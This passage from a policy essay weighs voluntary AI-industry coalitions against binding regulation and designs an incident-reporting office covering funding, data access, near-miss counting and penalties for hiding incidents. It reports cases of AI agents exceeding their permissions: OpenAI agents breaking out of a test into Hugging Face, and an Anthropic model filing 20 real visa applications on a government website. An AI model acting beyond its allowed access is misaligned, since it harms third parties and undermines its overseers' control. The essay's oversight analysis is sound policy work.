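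The coalition first tried to persuade 44 companies to publish principles for ethical AI, and 19 did so within a year and a half. Some told the Alliance privately that pressure from investors had prompted or hastened the decision. But ChatGPT came out about two months after the coalition's launch and gave every technology company a new reason to publish something, so this is another before-and-after figure that can't isolate the coalition's effect. The Alliance calls such principles a "safe" disclosure. Among companies that had them, the share mentioning human rights fell from 60 to 53 percent. By late 2025, Microsoft was the only one of the five largest technology companies that actively engaged with the coalition.

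This is one case, but it fits the Northwestern result that coalitions following the model did no better than others. The members of those school coalitions all wanted children to read, so there is less reason to expect the five conditions to work among competitors, except on tasks where every member gains, such as warning each other about jailbreaks.

The three-year timetable does not transfer. School results move slowly because children take years to pass through the grades, whereas a few companies can change a practice quickly. METR published its first reports from inside Anthropic about two months after Amodei promised to let outside evaluators in. Waiting three years would also be risky because AI models are improving quickly. METR estimated in October that Anthropic's models were improving at twice their earlier pace. If that continued, they would make about six years of progress at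 the old rate in three years.

The opioid trial is a closer precedent for AI safety than the schools are, because its coalitions took so long to organize that most of their measures started late. An AI coalition that starts by debating its common agenda could be delayed in the same way. It would do better to adopt a few measures that someone has already drafted and review them every few months.

### Tested measures

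Communities That Care towns chose from programs that had already worked in studies, but AI safety has no comparable list. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October 2026, NIST and two federal security agencies issued voluntary recommendations on how developers should plan for and handle incidents during training. A coalition could start with these, but nobody can yet show that a given practice makes a catastrophe less likely.

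A list for AI would therefore have to rest on more immediate results, such as how often a monitor catches violations that testers plant. Each entry would also need an expiry date, because a monitor that catches violations by one generation of models may miss those by the next.

California's SB 53 could help build such a list. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that the law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies can then check that evidence. They see this as a way to avoid both locking in bad rules by acting too early and leaving people exposed by acting too late.

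The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal to apply nuclear regulation's principle of "affirmative safety" to AI, which would require developers to demonstrate that certain risks stay below set limits. This rightly puts the burden of proof on developers. But nuclear engineers can estimate from long experience how often a pump or valve fails, while AI companies have no comparable record for estimating how often a model will deceive its developer.

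### Backbones and their funders

The finding about backbone organizations applies more strongly to AI than to schools, because an AI company that funds a safety body is funding scrutiny of itself. A foundation that funds an education coalition may want flattering results, but it did not cause the reading problem.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning such a body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on a common standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Li Jia, writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026), lists its planned tasks: supporting outside tests before release,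 writing rules for reporting incidents, spelling out how companies should keep their voluntary promises, and accrediting auditors.

These are sensible tasks, but the companies would be choosing their own judges. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes three safeguards for private oversight bodies: staff could have to sell their shares in AI companies, people who recently worked at one could be barred from the board, and the law could cap the percentage of staff with industry experience. Each safeguard would shrink an already small pool of experts. A strict rule for the board and a looser one for technical staff would be a reasonable compromise, since the board decides what to publish.

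A backbone organization that doesn't answer to the companies can publish the names of those that ignore it, as the World Benchmarking Alliance can.

### Inclusion

In the community coalitions, including affected people had a clearer effect on who benefited than on whether results improved. The same is likely true of AI harms that fall on particular groups, such as people misidentified by facial recognition. This finding matters less for a catastrophe that would hurt everyone, because prevention would benefit people widely, whoever sits on the board.

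The practical case for including outsiders is stronger in AI than it was in schools, because outsiders often notice failures first. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Some of those people may have been the provider's own engineers, so the figure does not measure what civil society would add. But companies cannot see everything that happens after a customer connects a model to other software.

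Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point to a larger blind spot, which is that frontier developers may not know about attacks that use AI models anyone can download. A coalition made up only of those developers could miss such attacks. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that downloadable models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

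### Sanctions and regulators

Researchers who compare AI with other industries mostly look to nuclear power and aviation. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as the closest parallel because a single failure can cause so much damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) also compares AI companies to nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island, because one company's disaster would damage the reputation of all of them. INPO used that shared risk to pressure weak utilities, with help from the regulator and the industry's mutual insurer. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't have a regulator or a mutual insurer supporting it in this way.

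The chemical industry deserves more attention than it gets in this work, because it is the one case where researchers could compare members of a voluntary program with non-members. The result is discouraging, since Responsible Care did not measurably reduce pollution, which mostly harmed the neighbors, yet the industry's reputation recovered. AI companies face a similar temptation to restore their reputations without reducing the harm they do to others. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, the first victim was another company.

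The need for outside force therefore transfers to AI, but AI's regulators are harder to rely on. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) rated the labs' voluntary commitments as failing on four of six measures and strained on the other two. It also noted that no institution could compel a lab to delay or withdraw a model. Two months later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to compel Anthropic to withdraw two models. So the US government can force a withdrawal, but it improvised the method and cannot use it on a Chinese developer.

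State enforcement is also weak. California's emergency services office, which receives incident reports, lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. INPO could threaten utilities because the nuclear regulator could shut down a plant, but no state official has comparable authority over an AI model.

### Build voluntary coalitions now

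Supporters of voluntary coalitions can argue that companies understand their models better than any legislature and can act on that knowledge within weeks. Matias and Zhang report that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other developers looked for similar incidents and found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A standing coalition would make such searches routine. A voluntary body can also include companies from countries that would never accept each other's laws, as the Seoul commitments did.

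This position relies on CAST and INPO, the two industry coalitions with the best safety records, and on recent steps such as METR's access to Anthropic. But neither industry offers a comparison group. Both also had a strong regulator, while the planned standards authority is due to launch without one. According to Li Jia, Meta and many developers of open models would probably not face the authority's first round of evaluations.

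AI companies also keep making new pledges faster than anyone checks the old ones. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to a "human-centred approach". The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the principles after a meeting with King Charles (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

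### Put binding rules first

The opposite argument is that a voluntary coalition gives governments a reason to wait and gives companies credit they have not earned. The evidence for this comes from Responsible Care, MSI Integrity's review of 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives, and AI companies that weakened their own promises. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down*, former congressman Brad Carson (2026) urged Congress to act before it is too late. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills would now create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

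The history of the standards authority gives some support to the claim that coalitions cause delay. Li Jia reports that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. But a draft executive order for a joint public-private regulator had already stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, so individual companies blocked it without a coalition. California, New York and Illinois also passed their laws while the Frontier Model Forum was operating. Coalitions can serve as an excuse for delay, but there is little evidence that they are its main cause.

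Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three bills, would take effect only 18 months after the bill passes, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. A "binding rules first" approach therefore still needs a plan for those 18 months.

### Let coalitions write the standards that law enforces

The third position combines the companies' knowledge with the government's power. Its best precedent is the aviation team's advice on terrain warnings, which the FAA made mandatory within three years of the team's founding. California's law already requires large developers to explain how they build industry-consensus best practices into their safety frameworks, so a coalition's standard could have some legal force as soon as it exists. The White House Accord followed a similar path. Hashim and colleagues report that companies promised in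 September to hire outside auditors, and that by early December the White House's AI task force had set a deadline of December 31.

According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the planned authority copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. But FINRA's power comes from the state. The law requires most brokerage firms to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of FINRA's rules. Without compulsory membership, an AI developer that dislikes a standard can decline to join.

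Another danger is that companies will write standards they already meet and so avoid having to improve. The US government accused carmakers of something similar, jointly delaying pollution controls. *A Framework for the Private Governance* proposes that the government license several private bodies, which would compete to oversee developers. Competition could make these bodies efficient, but companies could also choose the most lenient one.

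The third position fits the industry evidence best, because the coalitions that seem to have worked had a regulator that could act on what they learned. This position depends on legislators setting a deadline, because it becomes equivalent to the first if the coalition can take as long as it likes to write the standard.

### An incident-reporting scheme: who runs it

Suppose some frontier developers, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society groups agree to share reports of AI incidents. Nobody has tried this particular design, so each choice below about how to set it up is based on a finding about coalitions in other fields.

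Neither the companies nor a regulator should run the reporting scheme. In aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports for the FAA (*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025), so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that licenses them. Airlines, regulators and accident investigators are also separate institutions. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), without that separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them.

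A small independent office at a university or nonprofit could take NASA's role. Because backbone organizations depend on their funders, developers would pay fixed fees into a pool five years in advance, and governments would match the fees. Developers would hold three of eleven board seats, and the institutes, academics and civil society groups would hold the other eight.

The office would also need investigators who can demand logs and interview staff under an agreement that members sign when they join. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), today's public databases of AI incidents lack the investigators that aviation has. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that European rules don't require an independent outside investigation either. OpenAI told European authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but its report did not trigger such an investigation.

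### Who sees the data

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studied nine hazardous industries and found that reporting systems are rarely designed for both learning and punishment, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to a body that fines them. The office would therefore handle learning, while companies would still send legally required reports to governments separately, and each group would see the information its role requires.

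| Who | What they would see |
|---|---|
| The office's analysts and investigators | Full reports with company names |
| Other developers | Technical warnings without the company's name, within a day |
| Safety institutes | Full reports of serious incidents |
| Academics and civil society members | Records without company names, under a confidentiality agreement |
| The public | Combined totals, and the share of agent activity that each company monitors |

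EU aviation law combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with protection for reporters and the removal of identifying details, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026). Removing names will work less well for AI because, while thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake, only a few companies could have built a given agent, and rivals may guess which one. The office could merge rare categories until each contains at least five reports, though this would lose some detail.

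### What the scheme counts

The scheme would count near misses, because catastrophes are too rare to show a trend. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for monitoring near misses in AI. The scheme would count agents that exceed their permissions, users who get past safeguards, and serious violations that a monitor missed, whether or not anyone was harmed. It would clearly count the Hugging Face break-in, which California officials said did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI.

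Members would also need rules for counting repeats. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model, told to fill out a practice government form, had found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Under the scheme, this would be one incident with 20 occurrences. The record would include both when the model acted and when Anthropic noticed, since a long gap is a sign of weak monitoring.

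Raw totals would still mislead, because a company whose models do more work has more chances to fail. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), such counts cannot separate more harmful systems from more widely used ones. Suppose one developer reports 40 violations in 2 million hours of monitored agent activity, and another reports 60 in 6 million hours:

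40 / 2 = 20 violations per million hours

60 / 6 = 10 violations per million hours

The second company has more violations but half the rate.

Anyone could file a report, including users, employees and researchers. This follows from the finding that someone other than the members should record the figures where possible. It would also help the office to estimate what companies leave out. Suppose companies report 60 incidents in a year, outsiders independently report 20, and 12 appear on both lists. Companies then reported 12 of the 20 that outsiders found, or 60 percent. If that share holds for all incidents, the true total is

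60 × 20 / 12 = 100 incidents.

The real number is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. Outsiders may also never see incidents inside a company's offices, so embedded evaluators would have to check for those.

### What happens to a member that hides an incident

If a company reported an incident within 72 hours of noticing it, the office would not name the company, and participating regulators would agree not to base a penalty on the voluntary report unless someone was hurt or the company had acted recklessly. A company that hid an incident would lose both protections.

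The penalty has to outweigh what the company gains by hiding. Suppose that reporting an incident would delay a new model and cost the company $50 million, and that a hidden incident has a one in five chance of coming to light. A fine deters hiding only if it exceeds

$50 million / 0.2 = $250 million.

New York's maximum fine for a first failure to report is $1 million. If four in five hidden incidents came to light, the fine needed would fall to $62.5 million. Employees are the most likely to reveal them, but LawAI notes that California's penalty for violating its whistleblower protections is only $10,000. The scheme would need a channel for employees to report directly to the office, and members would have to promise in writing not to retaliate.

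Since fines this large are unlikely, the office would copy INPO's escalation. It would write to the chief executive, then to the board, and then publish the company's name and refer the case to regulators. It could also take away the company's vote. It should not cut the company off from safety warnings, because that would leave the company's models easier to attack and put the public at risk.

Regulators would have to accept this arrangement, and the American government is already designing its own. After the visa incident, the White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a senior official in the Department of War, in charge of the reporting process, according to Hoefer. Foreign developers are unlikely to send candid reports to an American military official. They would be more likely to report to a separate office in their own country.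 These offices would use a common form and exchange records without names through the safety institutes. China is not part of the institutes' network, so reports about Chinese models would have to come mainly from users and researchers.
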